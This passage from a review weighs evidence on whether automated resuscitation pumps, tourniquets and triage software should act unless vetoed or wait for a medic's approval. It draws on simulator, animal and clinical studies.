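So the group had to decide when to step in, with how many aircraft and how far to take over, and each decision limited the others. Stepping in early meant involving many aircraft, because it wasn't yet clear which ones mattered, while stepping in late left time to instruct only a few, in great detail. Dekker and Woods doubt that training can remove the problem, partly because a controller who steps in early prevents any trouble and so never learns whether it would have happened. A medic who vetoes an increase in fluid gets slightly better feedback, since the casualty's blood pressure will keep falling if the veto was wrong, but by then the casualty has been harmed.

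This was a discussion among six people about a system that did not exist, so it produced no error rates. The proposed system also had no veto window. Controllers would have taken authority back from pilots who were already flying their own routes, which is closer to a medic finding a pump halfway through a correction than to a medic cancelling a countdown. The results are best read as a list of difficulties that a countdown would have to solve. A countdown settles when to step in, and it narrows the question of how far to intervene, because the medic can cancel one proposed change without taking over the pump. It does not help a medic who arrives after the last five changes have already gone ahead.

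Dekker and Woods also argue against relying on alarms that sound when a measurement crosses a threshold, because they usually sound too early or too late. They would prefer the machine to show its supervisor continuously how hard it is working to stay on target. A pump, for example, could display how much blood per minute it has needed to hold the pressure steady over the past 15 minutes. If that figure keeps rising, something is wrong even though the pressure looks fine.

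Rail signallers have found another way to deal with automation that doesn't ask for approval. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested three systems common on British railways with six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. The experiment took place on the simulator used to train and assess signallers. In the manual system, the signaller sets a route for every train. In the middle system, trains follow fixed paths the signaller has set up in advance. In the third, software uses the timetable to set almost all the routes and decides which train goes first. None of the three asks the signaller to approve a route.

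Each signaller worked for 30 minutes with each system, and halfway through, the researchers closed a station platform. The route-setting software cannot be relied on during such a disruption. The signallers placed electronic reminders on the signals around the platform instead of catching the software's mistakes one by one. These reminders prevent both people and software from setting a route through the signals. The signallers spent about 14 seconds on the reminders per 15 minutes with the automatic system, compared with two or three seconds with the other two systems.

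A reminder is in effect a veto given in advance. It suits a medic who is about to leave a casualty, because it works even if the medic cannot answer later. The medic could set a maximum flow, or a total volume that the pump may not exceed without approval. This is harder than the signallers' task, because they knew which platform had closed and the medic has to guess what the pump will get wrong.

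### Experiments that included both arrangements

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the capsule task in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*. At the lowest level of automation, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle level, the system diagnosed the fault and advised on the recovery. At the highest level, which was act-unless-vetoed, the system also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. In 10% of trials, the support failed completely and the operators had to find the fault themselves.

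Lorenz and colleagues found that when the support failed, the time operators needed to identify a fault increased less with the veto system, the highest level of automation, than at the middle level. This was despite operators with the veto system having done the least beforehand. Records of what operators looked at suggested that those who did not have to carry out the recovery themselves used the time to examine the fault. This is the most encouraging laboratory result for act-unless-vetoed, since it means that a person with a veto can stay well informed about what the machine is handling.

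Manzey and colleagues, who worked with almost the same task, are cautious about this result. The fixed veto interval put the groups under different time pressure, and all the groups improved a lot with practice, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. The middle group also had to carry out the advice by hand, so the experiment compares level 4 with level 6 and leaves out approval by button. It may matter more for design that the veto system always waited out its interval, so operators could not speed it up by agreeing early, whereas Manzey's students could finish sooner by confirming at once. The fixed wait may have given people time to look and no reward for hurrying. But a fixed wait also delays a treatment that the medic has already decided is right, so a pump would need a button to end the countdown early, which would bring back the temptation to hurry.

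Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, compared consent and exception directly in an unmanned aircraft simulator. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. The study found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen) between the two strategies or between the groups, and no sign that one strategy suited one group better. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, the master's thesis behind the article, reports the same null result and discusses the study's shortfalls at length.

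Small experiments often miss large differences, so failing to find one does not show that the two defaults are equivalent. Suppose that people catch 80% of wrong proposals under one default and 50% under the other, a difference that would matter greatly to a casualty. An experiment with one wrong proposal per person and 14 people in each group, the size that Manzey and colleagues used, would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. Manzey's experiment may also have missed real differences between its three aids.

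Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, did find a difference. Their participants supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets, under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. The decision aid was either always right or right 95% of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, although its effects on workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the other conditions. This result deserves some weight because supervising several aircraft is more like caring for several casualties than flying one aircraft is. But the setup favoured recommend-and-wait, because the operator had every aircraft on a screen within reach and could answer a request for consent without leaving the others.

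These comparisons do not support a confident estimate of how much better or worse people check when they veto than when they approve. One favours consent, one found no difference, and the one that favours the veto has a serious confound. A designer should probably assume that checking is mediocre under both defaults and that either could turn out better.

### Workload, speed and practice

The evidence is much better on the general effects of a machine taking over more of a job. In the signalling experiment, signallers rated their workload aloud from one to nine every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

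| | Manual | Fixed paths | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload before the platform closed | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Average workload afterwards | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Average performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

The automatic system produced the lowest workload and the most consistent scores. Its score advantage over fixed paths was too small to be statistically significant with six people, and Balfe and colleagues note that an intermediate level of automation may bring much of the benefit at a lower cost. When the platform closed, workload rose most steeply with the automatic system, because the signallers suddenly had to get involved, but it still stayed below that of the other two systems. This partly answers the worry that automation helps when little is happening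 but becomes a burden in a crisis, although the crisis here was a single closed platform, which the researchers chose because it required few conversations and no special safety rules.

Manzey's results on routine work support the same conclusion. Students with the aid that acted on approval reported the largest fall in workload, and they immediately got better at remembering the carbon dioxide readings, while the other aided groups improved more slowly. All three aids diagnosed equally well, but these students accepted diagnoses faster, partly because they checked less. To check a diagnosis unambiguously for the most complicated faults, students had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and those whose aid did the repair were more likely to skip that step.

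Skipping tests of this kind would be a problem when treating a casualty. To find out whether a low reading is real, the medic may have to move the cuff and measure again, or feel for a pulse, which takes a free hand. If people get used to a device doing the work and stop checking for themselves, a button press is weaker evidence of a check than it appears.

When the students went back to manual work in the final block, all the aided groups were as good at diagnosis as before, and faster. The two groups that had been carrying out repairs themselves were considerably better at keeping the oxygen in range by hand than in the first block, whereas the group whose aid did the repairs was slightly worse. The effect was fairly weak, but Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding by Endsley and Kiris (1995) from a planning task. People took longer to decide after they lost the support of an automated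 system, and the worst affected had used one that acted with their consent. Manzey and colleagues also say that Lorenz and colleagues had similar results on returning to manual control.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to test whether this trade-off is general. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also worsened situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation selected an action instead of only analysing information.

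Both defaults come after that step, because a device that proposes an action has already selected it. Changing from act-unless-vetoed to recommend-and-wait may therefore restore less of the medic's awareness than people expect. The change also gives medics no manual practice, because the pump adjusts its own flow in both cases. A unit worried about medics losing the skill would do better to have them occasionally set the pump by hand, in cases where a mistake does little harm.

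### From the simulator to the casualty

Every participant in these experiments sat at a display with the system's information a click or a glance away, so they could nearly always respond. The results therefore provide evidence about how well people judge a proposal once they attend to it, but almost none about the response probability. Recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute occupies a person far less than holding pressure on a wound. The simulators could have included a task that demanding, such as leaving the room to do something that could not be interrupted, but none did.

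The error rates were also artificial, and the experiments tested neither a device that is almost always right nor one that is usually wrong. Each of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict, and the support failed in a tenth of the trials run by Lorenz and colleagues. If a real device is right for weeks on end, medics will probably check it less than these participants did. If a device detects rare bleeds, more than half of its proposals could be wrong, and its users might start to veto everything.

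The right answer was also always on the screen. In Manzey's task, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and between a third and a half of the aided students still followed it. A medic has to judge from a cuff reading that may be faulty, in a patient whose internal bleeding nobody can see. Medics seem unlikely to catch a larger share of errors under those conditions, although a medic who can touch the patient has information that no student had.

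Real danger might make medics perform better or worse than the students, who faced none in the simulated capsule and received €70 whatever they did. It might make medics more attentive, but Olson cites a review which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to lock in on one strategy. Pilots and signallers made these errors despite years of experience with their systems.

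A more useful experiment would be fairly cheap. It would give each of a few dozen medics three manikins, one on a pump and two needing tasks that occupy both hands. The pump would make the same proposals to everyone, some of them wrong. It would wait for approval in half the sessions and count down to acting in the other half. The countdown should last as long as the time-out for approval, because a difference in time pressure makes the results of Lorenz and colleagues hard to interpret. The researchers should record separately how often medics answered, how many wrong proposals they stopped and how many right ones they blocked. They should also score the care of the other two casualties, since a default that gets more answers by drawing the medic away from a bleeding wound may do more harm than it prevents.

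## Tests of resuscitation systems that advise and systems that act

Researchers have tested resuscitation systems with both defaults on living subjects, which is rare in casualty care. The tests provide good evidence on whether a pump can maintain blood pressure, but much less on what happens when the person who should respond to the pump is busy, because somebody was nearly always watching.

### Seven bled volunteers

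The closest comparison in people is a small study, *Closed-Loop and Decision-Assist Guided Fluid Therapy of Human Hemorrhage* (2017), in which Hundeshagen, Kramer and colleagues bled seven healthy volunteers and then restored their blood pressure with fluid. Each volunteer had a different method on each visit: a formula that set a fixed dose by body weight, software that recommended the fluid (decision assist), or a closed loop.

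| | Formula | Decision assist | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid given, per kilogram of body weight | 30 ml | 5.6 ml | 4.2 ml |
| The same for a person of 80 kilograms | 2,400 ml | about 450 ml | about 340 ml |
| Change in fluid outside the blood vessels, per kilogram | +17 ml | +3 ml | −0.3 ml |

All three methods reached the target pressure within an hour. With the formula, mean arterial pressure first fell by another 10 millimetres of mercury, and after 20 minutes it was 57, compared with 69 under the closed loop. More than half of the formula's fluid had also leaked out of the blood vessels into the tissues, where it does not raise blood pressure.

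The two automated methods differed far less from each other than from the formula. The closed loop gave 1.4 millilitres per kilogram less than the adviser, or about 110 millilitres for an 80-kilogram person. The amounts varied by two or three millilitres per kilogram within each method, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit over the formula therefore seems to come from software that matches the dose to the response, whether or not it also runs the pump.

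That is encouraging for recommend-and-wait, but only where somebody is there to answer. Volunteers losing blood in a clinical research laboratory have staff around them, so the adviser presumably never waited long. The default matters mainly when nobody answers, and Hundeshagen and colleagues did not test a case where the medic could not come.

### How many prompts an hour

A study in rats gives an idea of how many responses an advisory system might require from its user. In *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock with fluid alone*, Libert, Chenegros and colleagues (2018) bled anaesthetised rats to a mean arterial pressure of about 30, held them there for an hour, then resuscitated them for another, aiming for a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) of 80 to 90. In one group, an intensive care anaesthetist switched a pump on and off by hand. In two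 others, a closed-loop controller set the flow.

The physician kept the pressure in range for 77% of the hour, with a median of 29.5 interventions. One controller, which adjusts the flow according to the current and accumulated error, kept it in range for 81%. The other, which used fuzzy logic, a set of if-then rules for loosely defined categories such as "low" or "near target", did so for 65%. With ten rats in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers excluded three more rats in the physician's group that died early in the resuscitation, so the comparison may overstate how well manual care performed.

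If a medic had to answer a prompt for every change of flow, four casualties who each needed 29.5 changes an hour would produce 118 prompts an hour, or about one every 30 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for the two controllers and for a third, which gave fluid together with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels.

| Who or what set the treatment | Changes per hour (median) | Prompts per hour for four casualties | Average gap between prompts |
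|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, fluid only | 29.5 | 118 | 31 seconds |
| Fuzzy logic controller, fluid only | 37.8 | 151 | 24 seconds |
| Error-based controller, fluid only | 1,159 | 4,636 | 0.8 seconds |
| Controller for fluid and norepinephrine | 55 | 220 | 16 seconds |

Manzey's students needed 20.9 seconds for each approval. At that rate, 118 prompts an hour would take 41 minutes to answer, not counting the time the medic needs to walk between casualties and dress wounds. A medic under that load would soon start approving prompts without reading them, or stop answering.

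The figure of 118 is only a rough guide. A rat's circulation responds faster than a person's, so a human casualty would probably need fewer changes. The physician could only switch a fixed flow on or off, which may take more interventions than adjusting it. But the physician had nothing else to do, which Libert and colleagues think may have made manual care look better than it would be in practice.

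The number of prompts also depends heavily on the design of the controller. The fuzzy logic controller worked from the average pressure over each minute, while the error-based one used a continuous signal and made about 30 times as many changes for a similar result. A slower design can reduce the number much further. Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, used a controller that works in 15-minute cycles, with five minutes each to give a treatment, let it take effect and measure the result. If each cycle produced one prompt, four casualties would generate 16 an hour, which a medic working at the students' speed could answer in less than six minutes. But a medic who misses one of these prompts may leave the casualty on the old treatment for 15 minutes.

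So approval of every change is unworkable for a fast controller with several casualties, but it is feasible for a slow one.

The controller for fluid and norepinephrine brought the rats into range in a median of 160 seconds, compared with 434 seconds for a physician using both. Much of that difference may come from the protocol, which allowed the physician to raise the norepinephrine dose only once every three minutes. A medic who followed the same dosing steps with an advisory system would probably take about as long.

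### Starting earlier

Software might also help by detecting a bleed sooner. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* (Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) compared a closed-loop system with 20 anaesthesiologists, 11 of them still in training, on a computer simulation of an operation. The simulated patient was a healthy woman of 40 who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. Five minutes into the bleed, the researchers told each doctor that the surgeons were reporting heavy blood loss.

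The closed loop first gave fluid at 16.0 minutes on average, and the doctors at 21.5 minutes. The closed loop gave more fluid in total, 2,675 millilitres against 1,968, and average cardiac output was higher, at 5.9 litres a minute against 5.2. Mean arterial pressure did not differ significantly. The fully qualified doctors did no better than the trainees.

Rinehart and colleagues' results count these minutes from the start of the bleeding, which is hard to believe because it would mean that the doctors waited more than 16 minutes after the surgeons warned them of heavy blood loss. The bleeding began 15 minutes into the simulation. If the minutes were counted from the start of the simulation instead, the doctors gave fluid about a minute and a half after the warning, which is much more plausible. The software's lead of five and a half minutes is the same either way, but on the second reading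 the doctors responded quickly to the warning and the software acted before it.

The software had this lead because it used pulse pressure variation, which is how much the strength of the pulse changes with each ventilator breath. A large variation is a sign that the heart would pump more blood if the patient were given fluid. In an earlier part of the study, with a similar bleed, the variation reached 10% after about seven minutes, whereas mean arterial pressure took 16 minutes to fall by 10%. The doctors could see the variation on their screens but apparently used it less.

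An advisory system running the same software would have issued its prompt at the moment the closed-loop system started the pump. The simulation therefore measures the value of detecting the bleed, but shows little about the value of acting without approval. An approval step might add a few seconds when a doctor is sitting at the monitor, but it added four minutes for the medic in the cellar.

The early start also seems unlikely to carry over to a battlefield. Pinsky and colleagues point out that pulse pressure variation becomes a poor guide when patients breathe for themselves, as many wounded soldiers do. The extra 700 millilitres may not help them either, because clear fluid dilutes the substances that make blood clot. This is one reason the European guidelines that Libert and colleagues cite recommend restricting such fluid until the bleeding is under control.

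### When fluid stops working

The U.S. Army's adaptive resuscitation controller, which sets its flow rate by how much earlier fluid raised the pressure, has had a much harder test. Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, bled anaesthetised pigs weighing about 40 kilograms until their mean arterial pressure was 35. Three of the 15 pigs died before the controller started, probably because of a monitoring catheter in the heart. In the other 12, the controller infused the pigs' own blood to reach a target of 65, then held the pressure for two hours with crystalloid, a clear salt solution. The researchers then bled the pigs again and let the controller resuscitate them with crystalloid alone.

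| | First resuscitation (blood, then crystalloid) | Second resuscitation (crystalloid only) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 12 | 11 |
| Average time to reach the target | 2.0 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Average overshoot, as a share of the target | 14% | 8% |
| Time spent no more than 5 below the target | 93% | 92% |
| Average flow | 30 ml a minute | 52 ml a minute |
| The same flow over two hours | about 3.5 litres | about 6.2 litres |

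Pressure readings were about as good in the second resuscitation as in the first, but six litres is a very large amount of fluid for a 40-kilogram pig. The share of red cells in the pigs' blood fell to 69% of its earlier level after the second resuscitation, compared with 93% after the first, so each litre of blood carried much less oxygen.

In some pigs, blood pressure stopped rising with more fluid before reaching the target. Snider and colleagues acknowledge that the controller keeps infusing when this happens, because it is designed only to reach the target pressure. They name heart failure and fluid in the lungs as likely consequences, and one pig suffered heart failure while the controller was infusing crystalloid at a high rate.

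As a safeguard, the researchers measured the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which rises when the heart receives more fluid than it can pump onwards. They lowered the target if this pressure passed 15, as they did for two pigs in the second resuscitation. An unattended casualty would have nobody to lower the target. The harm from this error would also grow with time, since the controller responds to a failed infusion with another one.

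A closed loop corrects many of its own errors. If one reading is too low, the pump gives too much fluid for a minute, until the next reading allows it to correct the rate. In the simulated operation, Rinehart and colleagues deliberately distorted the pulse pressure variation by up to 10 percentage points, which made no significant difference to the heart's output. The dangerous errors are those that persist, such as continuing to give fluid when the heart no longer responds to it. For such a pump, the estimated harm of a wrong treatment (h, in the comparison of the two defaults) should therefore depend on how long the error lasts. A single mistaken change of flow does little harm, but a mistaken goal that nobody corrects for an hour could be fatal.

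Recommend-and-wait does not remove this danger. If the medic approved a flow of 150 millilitres a minute and then left, the pump would keep running at that rate even after the software had computed that it should stop. A sensible designer would let any pump reduce or stop the flow without approval and require approval only for increases above a limit.

Researchers also disagree on how much overshooting the target matters. Snider and colleagues consider it much less concerning than undershooting in a bleeding patient, and introduced a performance measure that ignores it. This raises the first resuscitation's score from 78% to 93%. Libert and colleagues worry that a rapid rise in pressure will dislodge clots and restart the bleeding, so they capped their controllers' flow and lowered the cap once systolic pressure reached 70. The Army's pigs bled through a catheter that the researchers controlled,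 so overshooting could not reopen a wound. Libert and colleagues' caution seems right for a casualty with an unrepaired internal wound.

A casualty who no longer responds to fluid may be given a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026) tested ten automatic controllers for these drugs at the same Army laboratory. They used a bench rig of pumps and tubing that imitates the responses of pigs. Some controllers overshot the target pressure, others never reached it, and three did well enough for further testing. An unattended error with a vasopressor could be harder for a returning medic to notice than one with fluid, because the drug can hold the pressure near its target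 while the casualty is still short of blood.

### Transport without an attendant

Pinsky and colleagues came closest to testing treatment without a medic. They cut the livers of 15 anaesthetised pigs and let them bleed freely. Three pigs received no treatment, and two of them died within an hour. For the other 12, the researchers packed the liver with surgical pads and, 30 minutes after blood pressure collapsed, started a controller that ran four pumps, for blood, calcium, crystalloid and norepinephrine. All 12 survived to the end of the experiment, about three hours after the injury.

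Four of these pigs travelled while the controller worked. Two flew by helicopter for 24 and 36 minutes, and two went by ambulance to an airport and returned by air. Two safety officers on board checked vital signs and the anaesthetic but did not intervene in the resuscitation. The pigs that travelled took about as long to become stable (42 minutes on average) as the eight that stayed in the laboratory (49 minutes). Automated resuscitation is needed in transport. Pinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 report in *The Economist* of supply drones carrying wounded soldiers up to 45 kilometres without anyone beside them.

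The most useful result for the choice of default came from an accident. As the third pig left the ambulance, a cable between the pressure monitor and the computer came loose. The controller had no alarm for this, so the team took 10 minutes to notice and another 15 to restart the system. Meanwhile, the norepinephrine continued at its last dose, and when the readings came back, the pressure was higher than intended. The controller then reduced the drug by itself.

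People noticed the unplugged cable and reconnected it. In a drone, the drug would have stayed at the same dose until landing, and the controller would have given no more fluid if the pig had started bleeding again, and either error could be fatal. The researchers have since added alarms and firmer connections, but an alarm in an empty vehicle is useful only if it reaches somebody by radio. They monitored the last two pigs from the laboratory during the journeys and adjusted the flow of an anaesthetic pump remotely, so a distant clinician could probably have intervened.

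The fourth pig's problem came from the controller's rules rather than a malfunction. The rules allow a second unit of blood right after the first if the animal is still unstable. This pig was stable for 45 minutes after one unit and then got worse, when the rules allowed only crystalloid. A clinician might well have chosen blood. Pinsky and colleagues also warn that their system treats only shock from lost fluid or slack blood vessels. Somebody therefore has to rule out trapped air in the chest before leaving the device to work on its own.

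### Readings that go missing

All of these animals had a catheter in an artery, which gives continuous, accurate pressure readings. A medic in a cellar is far more likely to have an arm cuff. Both of the Army controllers that Rodgers and colleagues tested kept the pressure no more than 5 mmHg below the target at least 95% of the time with only one reading a minute. Those readings still came from the catheter, so the test covered infrequent readings but not inaccurate ones.

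The same study also compared a real cuff on the tails of nine pigs with the catheter. The cuff was within 10 millimetres of mercury of the true pressure only 54.5% of the time on average, and it gave no reading for over a quarter of the time, mostly when the pressure was low. A human arm should suit a cuff better than a pig's tail, but cuffs also work poorly in people with very low pressure. If a cuff consistently read 15 too low, a pump with a target of 65 would push the real pressure to 80 and hold it there, because a closed loop cannot correct this kind of persistent error.

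Rodgers and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the pressure from a light sensor like the one in a fingertip oxygen monitor. The network always produced a number, but that number was within 10 of the true value 91% of the time for one pig and only 24% of the time for another. When a cuff fails to get a reading, the device can at least detect the failure. An unattended pump would be safer with a sensor that sometimes gives no reading than with one that always gives a reading but is often wrong.

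*A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026), presented in August 2026, reports results from a newer version of Pinsky's system in pigs with the same kind of liver injury, this time without input from the arterial catheter. When the sensors lose the signal, as they do in severe shock, a backup program gives fluid and vasopressors until the signal returns. The backup program came on in every animal, on average 8.6 minutes after the injury, and the team successfully resuscitated all of them.

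When they have no data, the older version freezes the drug and gives no more fluid, while the newer one treats for shock. Treating is right if the signal was lost because the casualty's blood pressure collapsed, but wrong if a sensor fell off a stable casualty. The device could often tell these apart by checking whether the readings were falling before they stopped. How a device should handle missing data is a separate question from what it should do when a medic does not answer, but the two will often arise together, because a loose sensor matters most when nobody is there to refit it.

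Poropatich's group applied to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration in May 2026 for a status that speeds up the review of new devices. Its plans describe the prototype as a "closed loop decision support system", so it is not yet clear which default a commercial version would have.

### A pump and a tourniquet together

The supervisory program that Snider and colleagues built to coordinate an automatic tourniquet with the adaptive controller has so far run only on a bench rig, which circulated water through a silicone arm with a hollow channel for an artery. In five scenarios, each run three times, the program first had to stop the arm bleeding and raise the mean pressure to 95. In four of them, the researchers then loosened the tourniquet, started a second, internal bleed, or did both. The program detected a loose tourniquet and began to retighten it within 30 seconds, and it restored the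 pressure after each internal bleed.

The two devices would do very different amounts of harm if they acted wrongly. A tourniquet that tightens unnecessarily causes pain and some extra pressure on the limb, which a medic can undo on returning, but if it waits for approval while an artery is bleeding, the casualty may die before the medic returns. Retightening a tourniquet that a medic has already decided to apply is probably the clearest case for a device that acts by itself.

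A pump error could be much worse. Whenever the program suspects a bleed, it runs the pump at maximum flow, which was 1,200 millilitres a minute in bench tests. Rodgers and colleagues allowed each pig at most one litre of blood, to imitate a realistic supply, and the pump would use that up in 50 seconds at this rate. A false alarm could therefore waste a casualty's whole supply before a medic reached the screen, and even a 20-second veto window would help only if a medic was close by.

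Acting on a correct alarm can also be unsafe. In a wounded person, raising the blood pressure usually makes an open vessel bleed faster, so the pump could worsen the bleeding. The bench test could not show this because its simulated internal bleed ran at a fixed 240 millilitres a minute, whatever the pressure. It therefore made the program look safer than it would be for an unattended casualty. The bench target of 95 would add to the problem. The same laboratory used 65 in its later pig studies, following guidance to keep the pressure low until a surgeon can stop the bleeding.

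### The planned trial with combat medics

None of these studies put a medic under pressure, but one planned for summer 2026 would. A poster from the U.S. Army Institute of Surgical Research (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial at Fort Rucker in Alabama, with a target of nine Army combat medics. In a mock-up of a cramped evacuation vehicle, each medic would treat simulated casualties for 30 minutes under each of three conditions: ordinary care without support, telemedicine support from a clinician, and closed-loop fluid control.

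The researchers planned to record how many tasks the medics completed and how long they took, how quickly the simulated casualty reached a systolic pressure of 100, and how far the pressure then strayed from that level. The medics would also rate their workload and their trust in the technology. A dry run took place in February 2026, and the team expected to publish a full report by autumn. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

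The trial should be the first to measure how much of a medic's time a self-acting pump frees for other work. Freeing that time is the main argument for act-unless-vetoed. The remote support condition is also valuable because a distant clinician may be able to answer when the medic cannot. With only nine medics, the trial will detect only large differences. The team expected favourable results, including less work for medics and positive opinions of the technology, so the counts of completed tasks will be more convincing than the ratings.

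The trial will not compare the two defaults, because none of its conditions has a pump that computes a flow and waits for approval. If medics do better with the closed loop than without support, it will be impossible to tell whether the benefit came from the computed doses or from not having to approve them. A fourth condition, in which the same software waits for approval, would distinguish these explanations but take each medic 30 more minutes. The trial also has no planned measure of whether medics notice when the pump is wrong.

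## How triage advice fares in emergency care

A resuscitation controller that acts without approval gives a casualty fluid or drugs. A triage recommender does not treat casualties, so it is less obvious what acting without approval means for it. It can still change what happens to a casualty before a medic agrees, and some of those changes are much harder to undo than others.

### What software can do before a medic agrees

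RoboScout, a University of Maryland system, sends drones and robot dogs to search a disaster scene, and its software uses their readings to rate each casualty. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes a mock 13-vehicle pileup in Virginia where the ratings appeared as map pins on two medics' tablets: red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. Tucker mentions no step where a medic approved a pin. According to WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025), the dog can also shout "Medic, medic!" when it finds someone with critical injuries.

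Software could also send a vehicle or mark a casualty as "expectant", the military triage category for people unlikely to survive with the help available. The table ranks these actions from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | How to undo it | What a late correction cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list | One tap restores the old order | Minutes the medic spent with the wrong casualty |
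| Alert a medic or surgeon | A second message | The interruption, and some trust in the next alert |
| Send a vehicle | A radio call to turn it back | Time in which it could have collected someone else |
| Mark a casualty as expectant | One tap, if somebody looks at the casualty again | Possibly the casualty's life |

The expectant mark is only a database entry, as easy to change as the order of the list. It comes last because it sends the medic elsewhere, so nobody finds the error if the mark is wrong. If software wrongly moves a casualty to the top of the list, the medic goes to them and sees the mistake. A black pin on somebody who is alive also sends the medic elsewhere.

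### Prompts in a trauma room

TraumaFlow is a tablet program that prompts doctors with steps from trauma guidelines while they treat severely injured patients. It advises on treatment, not triage, but its evaluation is one of the few to count how emergency teams respond to advice they did not ask for. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, followed 30 cases at University Hospital Leipzig between December 2024 and May 2025. Eighteen residents (doctors in specialist training) used the program. The first author watched the teams and recorded 74 prompts that influenced or contradicted the teams' actions. Many other prompts concerned steps the teams were taking anyway.

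| What happened to the prompt | Share | Approximate number | Most frequent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team acted on it, and might otherwise have missed the step | 37% | 27 | Placing two intravenous lines (6), checking tetanus vaccination (6), a full physical examination (4) |
| Nobody acted on it or discussed it | 47% | 35 | Giving tranexamic acid (10) |
| The prompt was inappropriate | 16% | 12 | Immobilising the neck with no evidence of a neck injury (8), a tetanus booster with no open wound (3) |

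The researchers had planned to distinguish prompts that the team acknowledged and then overlooked from prompts that it overruled, but the published figures do not separate them. An observer cannot tell a doctor who silently rejects a prompt from one who never takes it in, so some of the 35 ignored prompts may reflect sound decisions.

Even so, the team visibly responded to at most 53% of the prompts, in a hospital room full of staff. A medic alone with several casualties is likely to have a lower response probability, q.

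Tranexamic acid helps blood clots last, and it works best soon after an injury. In ten cases, the patient may have needed it and did not get it. TraumaFlow cannot inject anything, but a version that acted unless vetoed could prompt a nurse to bring the drug, and the doctor would still decide whether to give it. If the program had handled all its prompts this way, staff would also have fetched about eight neck collars for patients who did not need them. That extra work seems acceptable. Preparing a treatment is a useful middle course between recommending it and giving it, at least where a nurse is free to help.

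TraumaFlow did not make the work feel easier. Residents using it averaged 35.0 on a workload scale from 0 to 100, and a control group treating ten other patients without it averaged 34.7. Some doctors said the frequent prompts and detailed documentation added effort. The control group was too small to reveal a modest difference, and ten of the 18 residents used the program only once, so practice might lower the score. The clearest gain was in record-keeping. Doctors completed 82% of the fields with TraumaFlow and 74% on the paper form for the same patients. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

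### Triage at the hospital door

Emergency departments use triage software on a far larger scale. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170,723 visits to three American departments in the 180 days before and after each one introduced such a program. The program estimates a patient's risk from vital signs, age, main complaint and similar data, and within seconds shows the nurse an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons. The nurse can assign a different level.

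After the software was introduced, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the two most urgent fell from about 27% to 25%. The median stay dropped from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 minutes of that drop to the software. Some of the researchers work for Danaher Diagnostics, a medical technology company, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in a hospital.

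In effect, nurses downgraded many patients under recommend-and-wait, and stays were apparently shorter. But a nurse was with each patient and had to assign a level before anything else could happen. The study can therefore show that the advice is useful, but not what a device should do when nobody answers its prompt.

It also does not count how often nurses overrode the program, a common omission. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of six studies, criticises the developers of a voice-operated triage system for not formally assessing whether nurses accepted it, and finds the same gap in research on other clinical advice. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that triage software and expert nurses agreed in 76% to 92% of cases, and that one Chinese department cut its average triage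 time by 23%. These agreement rates do not measure what nurses do when the software's rating differs from their own.

A high acceptance rate would not necessarily be good, because the quality of the advice varies so much. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage ratings of about 1,500 children by nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with those of physicians. Nurses matched the physicians 53.1% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. Both programs are now old, but the gap between them matters because nurses who accepted every suggestion would have matched the physicians much more often with ChatGPT 4o and slightly less often with Grok 3.

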